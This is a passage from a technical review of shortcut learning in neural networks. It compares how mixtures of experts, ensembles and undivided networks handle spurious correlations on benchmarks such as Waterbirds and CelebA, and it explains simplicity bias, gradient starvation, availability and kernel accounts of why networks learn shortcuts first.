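On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got slightly better worst-group accuracy from a new last layer than from training the whole network on balanced data (92.9% against 91.9%), but in the hybrid ResNet-18, a third of the added error remained, leaving the error at about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. The stronger correlation may explain part of this difference. For the transformer on watermarked photographs, a clean last layer left just under 3 percentage points of added error at the higher skew and about 2 at the lower one, where the attribute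 matched by design in 15 of 16 images. The procedures also differ, since the hybrid's last layer learns while the features are still changing, whereas DFR fits it afterwards. Applying both tests to the same networks would show which of these differences matters.

### The same question for a mixture of experts

A mixture can lose or ignore the causal feature in more places than a single network can. Suppose shared layers feed both a linear top-1 gate and two experts, each with its own hidden layers and output layer. The shared layers may not represent the bird feature. They may represent it, but the experts' hidden layers may discard it. Or the experts may use it, but the gate may route inputs by background alone.

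The matching test is to train the mixture on skewed data, freeze all of it except one part, and retrain that part on balanced data. The worked example predicts the following accuracies, averaged over the four groups, for a gate that starts out sorting by background:

| State of the mixture | Before | New gate | New output layers in the experts | New experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers lack the bird feature | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
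| Shared layers hold it, experts are constant | 50% | 84.1% | 50% | 84.1% |
| Experts use it but follow the class ratio | 65.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Experts use it and correct for the ratio | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A new gate repairs the mixture in both the second and third rows, although only the experts in the third row use the bird. When the experts are constant, the new gate itself becomes the classifier, so a successful repair does not show where the fault was. Retraining the experts' output layers distinguishes the two cases, because it works only if the experts' hidden layers still carry the feature.

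The test also needs the control that Izmailov and colleagues used, a mixture that never saw the skewed data, because new experts might learn to recognise the bird from the balanced data alone. In a classic mixture without shared layers, a linear gate receives raw pixels and may be unable to recognise a bird, in which case its failure would not be evidence about the experts.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a mixture on a spurious correlation and then retrains only the gate, only the experts or only the output layer on group-balanced data. Retraining only the gate is feasible, since Hyeon and Do did it to repair compressed language models, as cited in *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). They recovered substantial accuracy in models with many small experts, but little in Mixtral, where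 the gate has only eight experts per layer to choose from.

Other studies have done parts of this test. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counts how often each expert receives each class within a single visual style, such as photographs or sketches. These counts help show whether the gate routes by style or by class, but not what the experts could do with other inputs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs sent every image through every expert, but in networks trained without labels. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) fitted new classifiers for eight attributes at several depths of an ordinary ResNet-18 and found that accuracy changed with depth differently for each attribute. The depth at which a gate takes its input could therefore affect whether the background or the bird is easier for it to use.

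Chew and Wang's attention module is the closest analogue to a retrained gate, since it also computes weights from the input and was also trained on balanced data. On Dominoes images, accuracy on the minority groups was 67.5% after ERM, 75.6% with a new last layer, and 79.0% with both a new last layer and the module. But the module weights locations in one network's feature maps, all computed by the same layers. A gate weights experts that have each learned from different inputs, so a retrained gate can only choose among what those experts have learned.

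## How much accuracy is lost when the correlation changes?

On the standard benchmarks, an ordinary classifier's accuracy on its worst group has been between 17 and 54 points below its average. These figures come from 2019, when Sagawa and colleagues trained image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and a language network, BERT, on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. They used ERM and varied only how long and how freely the networks could fit the training data:

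| Data set | Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard (300 passes through the data) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| CelebA | Standard (50 passes) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| CelebA | One pass | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 65.7% |
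| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |

Average accuracy barely reflects these losses because the smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men, each make up only about 1% of their training sets. If waterbirds on land are the group at 60.0%, classifying them all correctly would raise the average by only 0.5 points. On CelebA, the strong penalty raised the average by a point but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points, so choosing the network with the higher average would mean choosing the one that does worse on the rare group.

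The Waterbirds averages above weight each group by its share of the training set. A network that scores 99% on the majority groups and 70% on the minority groups averages 97.6% with this weighting but 84.5% when all groups count equally, so two papers can report quite different averages for the same network.

### Recent figures and large pretrained models

More recent measurements on the same kind of network show no clear improvement. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) fitted an ordinary last layer to the features of a ResNet-50 and got 51.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 41.6% on the worst CelebA group. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 51.6% and 39.6%. They used a deliberately simple training setup, and the published ERM figures they cite are higher, at 72.6% and 47.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported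 74.9% and 46.9% in 2022. On Waterbirds, the training setup seems to affect worst-group accuracy more than the year of the study does. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports gaps of 13, 16 and 21 points between average and worst-group accuracy for ERM on three image benchmarks, including Waterbirds.

Larger pretrained models do not reliably close the gap. Octadion and colleagues also fitted last layers to three vision transformers: CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images; and a transformer trained on ImageNet classes. Across all eight combinations of network and data set, worst-group accuracy after ERM ranged from 20% to 84%, and the transformers produced both the lowest and highest values.

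The study focused mainly on *prediction sets*, where a classifier returns several possible labels and the set should contain the right one for 90% of images. With CLIP on Waterbirds, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Those birds made up 2.5% of the data, so 90% coverage of the other images kept the total near its target. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised coverage for the worst group to 85% without retraining. A measure of uncertainty averaged over all images can therefore hide poor performance on a small group, just as average accuracy can.

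Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained model less robust. In results listed in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.3% to 81.3%, but lowered its average accuracy on five test sets that differ from ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings, from 58.1% to 53.8%. The five sets differ from ImageNet in more than their correlations, so we can't attribute the whole drop to shortcuts.

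### The theoretical case for mixtures

Most of the evidence that mixtures of experts withstand such changes better comes from *domain generalisation*, in which a classifier trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and is tested on a kind it has never seen. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* that architecture matters as much here as the training method, and that mixtures have a suitable architecture.

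Their argument rests on a measure called *alignment*, which they take from earlier work on reasoning tasks. Suppose a network consists of n modules N₁ to Nₙ, and the rule it should learn splits into n functions f₁ to fₙ, one for each module. The alignment value is

n · maxᵢ M(fᵢ, Nᵢ),

where M(fᵢ, Nᵢ) is the number of examples that module Nᵢ needs to learn fᵢ to a given precision. Lower values mean a better fit. If a rule splits into four parts that take 500 examples each, the value is 2,000. The earlier work proved that, under certain assumptions, a network can learn a rule if its alignment value is no larger than the number of training examples.

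Li and colleagues extend this result to changes of distribution. They assume that two rules both fit the training data, an invariant rule that still holds on the test data and a spurious rule that fails there. They also assume that the test data contain no combination of features that is missing from the training data or far rarer in it. Their first theorem then has two halves:

- If the alignment value for the invariant rule is at most the number of training examples, the network is accurate on the test data with high probability.
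- If the alignment value for the spurious rule is at most that number, the network is wrong on the test data with high probability.

Both conditions could hold at once, and the theorem would then predict both success and failure. Li and colleagues respond that only one holds if the permitted error is small enough. On this reading, a network fails when its architecture fits the spurious rule better than the invariant one.

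The proof does not cover the case that matters most for shortcuts, which is ordinary training where two rules compete to explain the same labels. It assumes that the modules train one after another and that each receives the correct intermediate outputs for the rule in question, so the network is in effect given the rule it is supposed to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is impractical and point to experiments in which ordinary training shows the same pattern.

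One experiment, which did not involve a mixture of experts, used artificial images with two cues that each predicted the class perfectly. One cue was a pixel in a fixed position, which suits a fully connected network. The other was a pattern that could appear in any patch, which suits a convolutional network. The networks were then tested on two sets of images in which a cue pointed to the wrong class, and each network failed completely on a different set. This supports the claim that architecture influences which of two equally predictive cues a network learns.

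A second theorem connects alignment to mixtures for if/else rules such as "if the input is of type 1, apply h₁; if it is of type 2, apply h₂". A top-1 gate can learn to recognise the type, and each expert can learn one branch. With N experts and no more than N branches, the alignment value is N + 1 times the number of examples needed to learn the hardest part, whether that is a branch or the gate's sorting. With fewer experts than branches, some experts have the harder task of learning several branches. Adding experts therefore helps at first, but eventually hurts because the factor N + 1 grows.

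Li and colleagues propose that object recognition follows conditional rules. An elephant in a sketch has no grey skin, but it still has large ears, tusks and a trunk, and a network might find them with rules such as "if this patch shows teeth, apply a filter for curved shapes". If so, a mixture should fit the invariant rule better than an undivided network.

### The same theorem fits the shortcut

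"If the background is water, answer waterbird; otherwise, answer landbird" is also an if/else rule. Its two branches are the constant experts from the earlier worked example, which need almost no training data, so only the gate has much to learn.

The following numbers are invented to show what the theorem implies. Suppose that recognising the background takes 100 examples. The rule for recognising the bird has two branches that take 400 examples each, or 1,500 if a single module has to learn the whole rule, and choosing between the branches takes fewer than 400. The alignment values are then:

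| Network | Background rule | Bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 2 × 100 = 200 | 2 × 1,500 = 3,000 |
| Two experts and a gate | 3 × 100 = 300 | 3 × 400 = 1,200 |

Compared with the undivided network, the mixture fits the bird rule much better and the background rule slightly worse, but both networks fit the background rule best. With 1,000 training examples, only the background rule meets the theorem's condition in either network, so the theorem predicts that both will fail on the test data.

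The two theorems therefore support mixtures only when the causal rule is complicated enough to benefit from being split among experts and no simple shortcut is available. Li and colleagues assume that the invariant rule has if/else structure, but they don't consider a spurious rule with the same structure. They also assume that both rules fit all the training data, which rules out minority examples like the 240 in Waterbirds.

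A router can learn to pick out the background without being trained specifically to do so. Li and colleagues trained a mixture with six experts per layer on the photographs that supply the birds in Waterbirds, along with copies in three artistic styles. The router assigned each image patch separately. In the examples they display, two experts mostly received background patches while others received the wings, beak and tail or the legs, and this division stayed much the same across styles. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that experts specialise in visual attributes. But predicting the label from the background also requires separating the background from the bird, which this router already does. The routes don't show whether later layers use the background to predict the label.

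### What the mixture scored

Li and colleagues built their mixture, which they call GMoE, from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. In two of its later blocks they replaced the feed-forward network with six experts, each of which started as a copy of the original, and a router that sends each patch to two of them. They tested it on DomainBed, a standard collection of domain-generalisation tasks, with ERM as the training method. The table gives accuracy on the domain left out of training, averaged over the choices of that domain:

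| Data set | What changes between domains | ResNet-50 | Same transformer without experts | GMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product and ordinary photographs | 67.5% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| TerraIncognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 42.0% | 48.5% |
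| DomainNet | Six styles of image | 41.2% | 47.3% | 48.7% |

The mixture beat the undivided transformer on all five datasets, by 2.5 points on average. It also did better on three others: car interiors (90.3% against 89.6%), tissue slides from different hospitals (93.7% against 91.1%) and satellite images (46.6% against 44.8%). The gain was largest, at 6.5 points, on TerraIncognita, which is the closest of these to a background problem because each fixed camera always films the same scene. This counts against the idea that mixtures are generally more prone to background shortcuts. But DomainBed doesn't set a fixed correlation between background and label or report accuracy by group, so these results don't show how well GMoE would classify waterbirds on land.

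The benefit depended heavily on where the experts were placed, so adding experts does not in itself protect a network. With experts in every second block instead of only two late blocks, the mixture scored below the undivided transformer on all five data sets, by 4.3 points on average with the same type of router. Li and colleagues' explanation is that visual attributes such as beaks and tusks are high-level features, which a network represents only in its later layers. Another possible reason is that changing six blocks disturbs more of the pretrained network than changing two.

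Pretraining explains part of the mixture's lead over ResNet-50. When Li and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with longer and more elaborate pretraining, its average accuracy on the first four data sets rose from 69.5% to 71.0%, closing about half of the gap to GMoE's 72.7%. (This average excludes DomainNet because the ResNet-50 in the table above trained on it for only a third as long.) The better pretraining also put the ResNet-50 ahead of the mixture on TerraIncognita, with 49.9% accuracy.

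None of these figures shows how much accuracy a network *loses*, because they give only its score on the new domain. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments does. They trained on a single style from DomainNet and tested both on that style and on the other five. Averaging their results over all six training styles gives:

| Network | Same style | Other five styles | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 22.7% | 38.1 points |
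| Transformer without experts | 66.2% | 27.9% | 38.3 points |
| GMoE | 66.9% | 28.5% | 38.4 points |

The mixture was the most accurate network in both columns, but it lost as much accuracy as the others when the style changed. Li and colleagues conclude from the results for paintings that its advantage is larger out of distribution than in distribution, but they compare relative improvements, which look large when accuracy is low. In percentage points, the mixture's lead over the undivided transformer is about the same, 0.7 on the training style and 0.6 on the others.

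### What happens when routing fails

Unlike the studies above, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, separate the experts' errors from the gate's, using a mathematical model. Each input has several blocks of features. Only one block carries a signal, but random noise affects every feature. The target is a number that depends linearly on the signal. An undivided linear model uses all the features. In the mixture, each expert handles one block and sees only its features, so the two models have the same total number of parameters.

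Sun and colleagues prove that if the gate always picks the right expert, the best possible mixture has an error no larger than that of the best possible undivided model. For example, suppose there are two equally common blocks with one feature each, the signal has variance 9, the noise has variance 1, and the target equals the signal. Each expert receives only inputs in which its feature carries a signal, so it multiplies the feature by 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In the undivided model, each feature is pure noise in half of all inputs, so the weight on each is 4.5/(4.5 + 1) = 0.82. The undivided model therefore shrinks the signal more and also adds noise from the block that has no signal.

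Now suppose that a test input with its signal in one block also contains a strong irrelevant signal, twice the usual strength, in the other. If this misleads the gate, the wrong expert answers. The mean squared errors, calculated from the model, are:

| Test inputs | Mixture | Undivided model |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Noise variance four times as high, correct routing | 3.3 | 5.7 |
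| Irrelevant signal in the other block, correct routing | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Irrelevant signal in the other block, wrong routing | 39.0 | 25.7 |

The mixture ignores the irrelevant signal completely when routing is correct, but when routing is wrong it ignores the relevant one, and its error is far larger than the 9.0 it would get by always answering zero. In this example, the mixture does better overall if the gate misroutes fewer than about 65% of the disturbed inputs. Sun and colleagues derive general formulas for both cases and conclude that specialised experts help when routing is correct but can do harm when it fails.

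If the gate responds to backgrounds, a waterbird on land resembles the disturbed input. The comparison is loose because the model's irrelevant block is uncorrelated with the target during training. The model therefore covers mis-routing but not the skewed class ratios that harmed the experts in the earlier three-case example.

Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly favour mixtures, though less uniformly than the theorem does. They fitted linear classifiers to the internal activations of a small language model and then added noise to the activations. On three of four text tasks, the mixture lost less accuracy than any of three undivided classifiers. On the sentiment task SST-2, for example, it lost 8.6 points, while the undivided classifiers lost at least 10.6. On the fourth task, sorting news articles by topic, the mixture lost the most accuracy, 7.8 points against 3.9 for the best undivided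 classifier.

Two large vision transformers also lost accuracy when noise was added to ImageNet photographs. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 46.6% in a dense transformer and from 84.8% to 59.7% in a mixture-of-experts transformer. The mixture used only 37% as many parameters for each patch. But it also had a different training recipe and received images at a resolution of 384 pixels instead of 224, which gives almost three times as many patches. It's unclear from this experiment which of these differences made the mixture lose less accuracy.

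A gate can also route inputs badly when a better expert is available. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained image networks with a layer of experts to resist adversarial inputs, images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. In most of the networks trained with one common load-balancing penalty, the gate did worse under attack than sending every image to the best single expert. Adversarial inputs differ from a changed correlation because the attacker searches for the most damaging alteration, but the result shows that good routing on ordinary images may not carry over to unusual ones.

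### Ensembles without a gate

An ensemble combines several networks without a gate. Each member trains on all the data, and every member contributes equally to every answer, so mis-routing cannot occur. Lin and colleagues explain with an example why this can reduce the harm from shortcuts. In the training images, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One network learns to use shape and background, and another learns to use shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

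| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network that uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two networks' outputs gives the correct answer, "dog", even though each network is wrong on its own, because their shortcuts favor different wrong answers while the shape always favors "dog".

Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified model. Suppose that each network uses n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, and that at test time each spurious feature takes a random value with probability p. The accuracy of a single network is then an increasing function of

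t = (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s.

Combining two networks that have no features in common replaces t with √2·t in the accuracy function, so the ensemble is more accurate than a single network. If the networks use exactly the same features, t stays the same and accuracy doesn't improve.

Their experiments agree with both cases. They made images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit perfectly in training. When each patch lost this link with probability 0.7 at test time, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% alone and 78.6% as an ensemble. At a probability of 0.9, the scores were 26.0%, 26.6% and 29.3%. With only one coloured cue, the ensemble helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut. Waterbirds has one dominant spurious attribute, so the theory gives little reason to expect an ensemble to help much there.

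An ensemble of two networks has twice the parameters of one, which could account for part of the gain. Averaging the networks' *weights* instead of their outputs avoids this problem because it produces a single network of the original size. For CLIP, averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights gave 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 63.0% on the five other test sets, compared with 81.3% and 53.8% for fine-tuning alone. The averaged network also correctly classified many images that both original networks got wrong.

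Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, varied how difficult the shortcut was to learn. Each digit class had its own set of N background photographs, so a network could get every training label right by memorising 10N backgrounds. The main test kept the same backgrounds but assigned them to the wrong digits. For small convolutional networks with about 62,000 parameters each, accuracy on this test was:

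| Backgrounds per digit | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With very few backgrounds, nearly every answer followed the background, and adding networks did not help. With 32 or more, a single network exceeded 91% accuracy. The large gain came between these extremes, where the share of answers that followed the background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. This fits Lin and colleagues' theory, since averaging can cancel only errors that the networks do not share. The gain also depended on the training loss. These networks were trained on squared error, and with the more common cross-entropy loss, the largest gain at any N was 5.3 points.

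In one comparison at nearly equal size, the thesis tested two networks with 349,000 parameters in total against one deeper network with 369,000. With 16 backgrounds per digit, the single network was 25.4 points more accurate. The size of this lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.4 to 42.5 points and Hidayat had excluded runs that did not fit the training distribution well. Larger networks were not always more accurate, however. With eight backgrounds per digit, the same deeper network reached only 26.6%, compared with 71.3% for the small one, possibly because larger networks can memorise more backgrounds.

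### Which comparisons are fair?

A mixture or ensemble may do better simply because it has more parameters or does more computation for each input. The table shows how far each comparison controls for these differences. The last column gives the advantage of the mixture or ensemble on changed data.

| Comparison | Parameters | Computation per input | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: GMoE against the same transformer without experts | 33.8 million against 21.7 million | Nearly equal (4.8 against 4.6 billion operations) | 2.5 points on average over five data sets |
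| Sun and colleagues: theorems on linear models | Equal | Lower for the mixture | Positive with correct routing, can be negative with wrong routing |
| Sun and colleagues: large vision transformers with noisy images | Not matched | Not matched (different image resolutions) | 13.1 points at the highest noise level |
| Lin and colleagues: two networks against one, 32 coloured patches | Double | Double | About 7 points at p = 0.7 |
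| Lin and colleagues: averaged CLIP weights against fine-tuned CLIP | Equal | Equal | 9.2 points on average over five test sets |
| Hidayat: eight small networks against one | Eight times as many | Eight times as much | 17.1 points with eight backgrounds per digit |
| Hidayat: two networks against one deeper network | Nearly equal | Not matched | −25.4 points with 16 backgrounds per digit |

In this table, only a theorem about linear models compares a gated mixture with a model that has the same number of parameters. Li and colleagues matched computation but not parameter count, and they did not test an undivided transformer with 33.8 million parameters, which would show how much of the 2.5 points comes from size. None of the mixture experiments both sets ρ to a known value and reports worst-group accuracy, so their results cannot be compared directly with the losses on Waterbirds and CelebA.

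## Why do networks learn the shortcut first?

Networks trained on Waterbirds come to rely on the background even though it doesn't match the bird type in 240 of the training images. Some explanations attribute this to the order of learning, in which a network learns the shortcut early and the shortcut then slows or stops the learning of the causal feature. These explanations differ on why the network learns the shortcut first.

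### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that simple functions can extract. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested it on artificial inputs whose coordinates each predict the label. They measured a coordinate's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that coordinate alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the coordinate.

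One of Shah and colleagues' data sets had a single linear coordinate and 49 five-band coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training networks on it, they replaced some coordinates with random values. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while randomising all the others did not change it. The same happened with 249 five-band coordinates. When they removed the linear coordinate before training, the networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so the bands were not too hard to learn.

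In a second data set, the simple feature, the linear coordinate, could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other coordinates, now with seven bands, could still give 100%. Six fully connected networks used only the linear coordinate and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the ambiguous examples in a way that did not generalize. The class ratios in the earlier worked example cannot explain this result, because the attribute there raised in-distribution accuracy, whereas these networks lost five points by relying on the simpler feature.

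Shah and colleagues also prove a version for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate and one three-band coordinate. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and the test error is already close to zero.

Their image experiment used the pictures with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. Four standard image networks gave the same outputs whatever the lower half showed. The last hidden layer can still encode the vehicle when the digit is not a perfect predictor, as the retraining tests showed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports sensitivity to the vehicle in the top-ranked components of trained networks, even when both halves predict the label perfectly.

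### What counts as simple?

Counting straight pieces works when a feature is a single number, but nobody can count them for "bird" or "water" in a photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes the field's reliance on partly synthetic images to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

There are other definitions of simplicity, which *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes are not equivalent. One ranks functions by how rapidly they vary with the input, and networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first. Another ranks patterns by the statistics that reveal them. Networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complex statistics. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that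 neither kind of simplicity is the cause. Networks may learn frequent patterns first, and those patterns may happen to be simple.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel, in *Complexity Matters*, measure a feature's complexity by how long a network takes to learn it. This definition makes "networks learn simple features first" almost true by definition, but it doesn't determine how much a quickly learned feature delays a slower one. They used binary inputs and features such as parity, the product of several ±1 inputs, which gets harder to learn with each added input. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. With unlimited fresh data, the network still learned the core feature perfectly at a correlation strength of 0.99.

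Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, define simplicity by description length. They treat a network as if it chose the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example needed to record the labels that the rule fails to predict. Suppose, with invented costs, that the background rule takes 100 bits and the bird rule 1,000, and that the bird rule is always right. At ρ = 0.95 the background leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so the bird rule becomes cheaper at about 3,100 examples. At ρ = 0.99 it takes about 11,100.

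On this theory, more data can also do harm, because a very large data set can justify a complicated rule that exploits peculiarities of the training environments. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on coloured digits with a small watermark, where colour was the simple shortcut and the watermarks were predictive but laborious to memorise. They report that networks switched between features as the theory predicts.

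### Gradient starvation

Simplicity may explain which feature a network learns first, but not why the second feature then lags. A possible mechanism for the lag is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of shortcuts in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

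The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output multiplied by the label. The margin is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. An example with margin m sends a gradient proportional to

1/(1 + e^m),

which is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.047 at m = 3. An example that the shortcut already classifies confidently therefore contributes little to learning anything else.

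The figures below apply this formula to ρ = 0.95. They assume the network has learned only the shortcut, so majority examples have a margin of m and minority examples have a margin of −m. The total is the push towards the causal feature.

| Margin from the shortcut | Push from the majority | Push from the minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.037 | 0.292 |
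| 2 | 0.113 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| 2.94 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.095 |

At a margin of 2.94, or ln 19, the examples that fit the shortcut and the 5% that contradict it pull the shortcut equally hard in opposite directions, so it stops growing. The causal feature still receives 19% of its original push, half of it from the contradicting examples. Imperfect correlation therefore slows learning of the causal feature but doesn't stop it. With no contradicting examples, the shortcut keeps growing and the push on the causal feature keeps falling, to 0.007 at a margin of 5.

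Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in very wide networks whose output is close to linear in the parameters. They also trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow straight gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

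*Spectral decoupling* is a proposed remedy that replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In the model used to analyze it, this makes progress on each feature independent of the others. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version used on CelebA had four settings, tuned separately for the two classes.

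Their other main test is weaker evidence for starvation, because starvation isn't needed to explain ERM's failure on it. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9 when colour agreed with the label in 85% of training images on average but only 10% of test images. ERM scored 23.7% on the test set, and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. But random label errors limited the digit's shape to 75% accuracy, so colour was the better predictor in training. The best rule for the training distribution would follow colour whenever the two disagreed, and it would score 10% on the test set.

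The effect also occurs with squared error, which does not saturate. The best rule based on the attribute alone then outputs 0.9a, and the gradient towards the causal feature again falls to 19% of its starting value. Any loss that measures remaining error will shrink this gradient once the shortcut has removed most of the error.

### Availability

Two features can predict the label equally well but differ in how easily a network extracts them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties *predictivity* and *availability*, and vary them separately. Each input combines two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Predictivity is the probability that a number's sign matches the label. Availability depends on how strongly the input amplifies the number and on how many layers of random nonlinear distortion hide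 it.

Some reliance on a shortcut is statistically justified, as the worked example showed. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only the excess as *shortcut bias*. With a core feature of predictivity 0.9, they found that:

- at equal predictivity, networks favoured the more available feature
- networks could favour a shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.85 if the input amplified it 64 times as much
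- the bias grew with depth
- linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

In photographs, a feature's area may act as amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. In Waterbirds, they held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than the best classifier's would have. It partly recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes do not alter the correlation, so class ratios cannot explain the improvement.

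It can be proved that a wide two-layer linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, while a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and class separation. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut when the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, and it assumes that examples of each class lie close together.

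### The kernel account

The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so it fixes the order of learning in advance. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of outputs over the data that the network learns independently of one another, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 10 and 1, when the network has learned 99% of the first, 63% of the error in the second remains.

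*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) derives the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for a linear network on clustered data. Larger clusters, and clusters further from the origin, contribute more to an eigenvalue, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues first. Since majority groups form the large clusters, the network starts with what those groups have in common.

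Their formula can be applied to a small example. Suppose the bird feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, the background feature averages +2 or −2 depending on the attribute, and both vary randomly around those averages with standard deviation 1. With ρ = 0.95, the two eigenvalues are 5.84 and 1.16. The faster pattern is a weighted sum in which the background counts 2.1 times as much as the bird. A network that has learned only this pattern correctly classifies 99% of examples in the majority groups but 8% in the minority groups. Learning the slower pattern as well partly corrects this, and after full training with squared error the network correctly classifies 98% of majority examples and 23% of minority examples.

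The fully trained network in this example still relies partly on the background because of the random variation. Without that variation, it would use only the bird. Lim and colleagues prove more generally that cluster sizes affect the final rule only when examples vary within clusters.

This result is compatible with the finding that linear networks have no shortcut bias, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond what the data justify, and they assume little variation within classes. Lim and colleagues count all reliance and allow substantial variation. A linear network can therefore rely heavily on the background, but no more than the best classifier does.

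*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that a similar model initially learns the shortcut faster if the shortcut's strength multiplied by 2ρ − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. The shortcut has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at ρ = 0.95, and more than twice as strong at ρ = 0.75. In the neural race, the correlation along each pathway similarly sets its learning speed.

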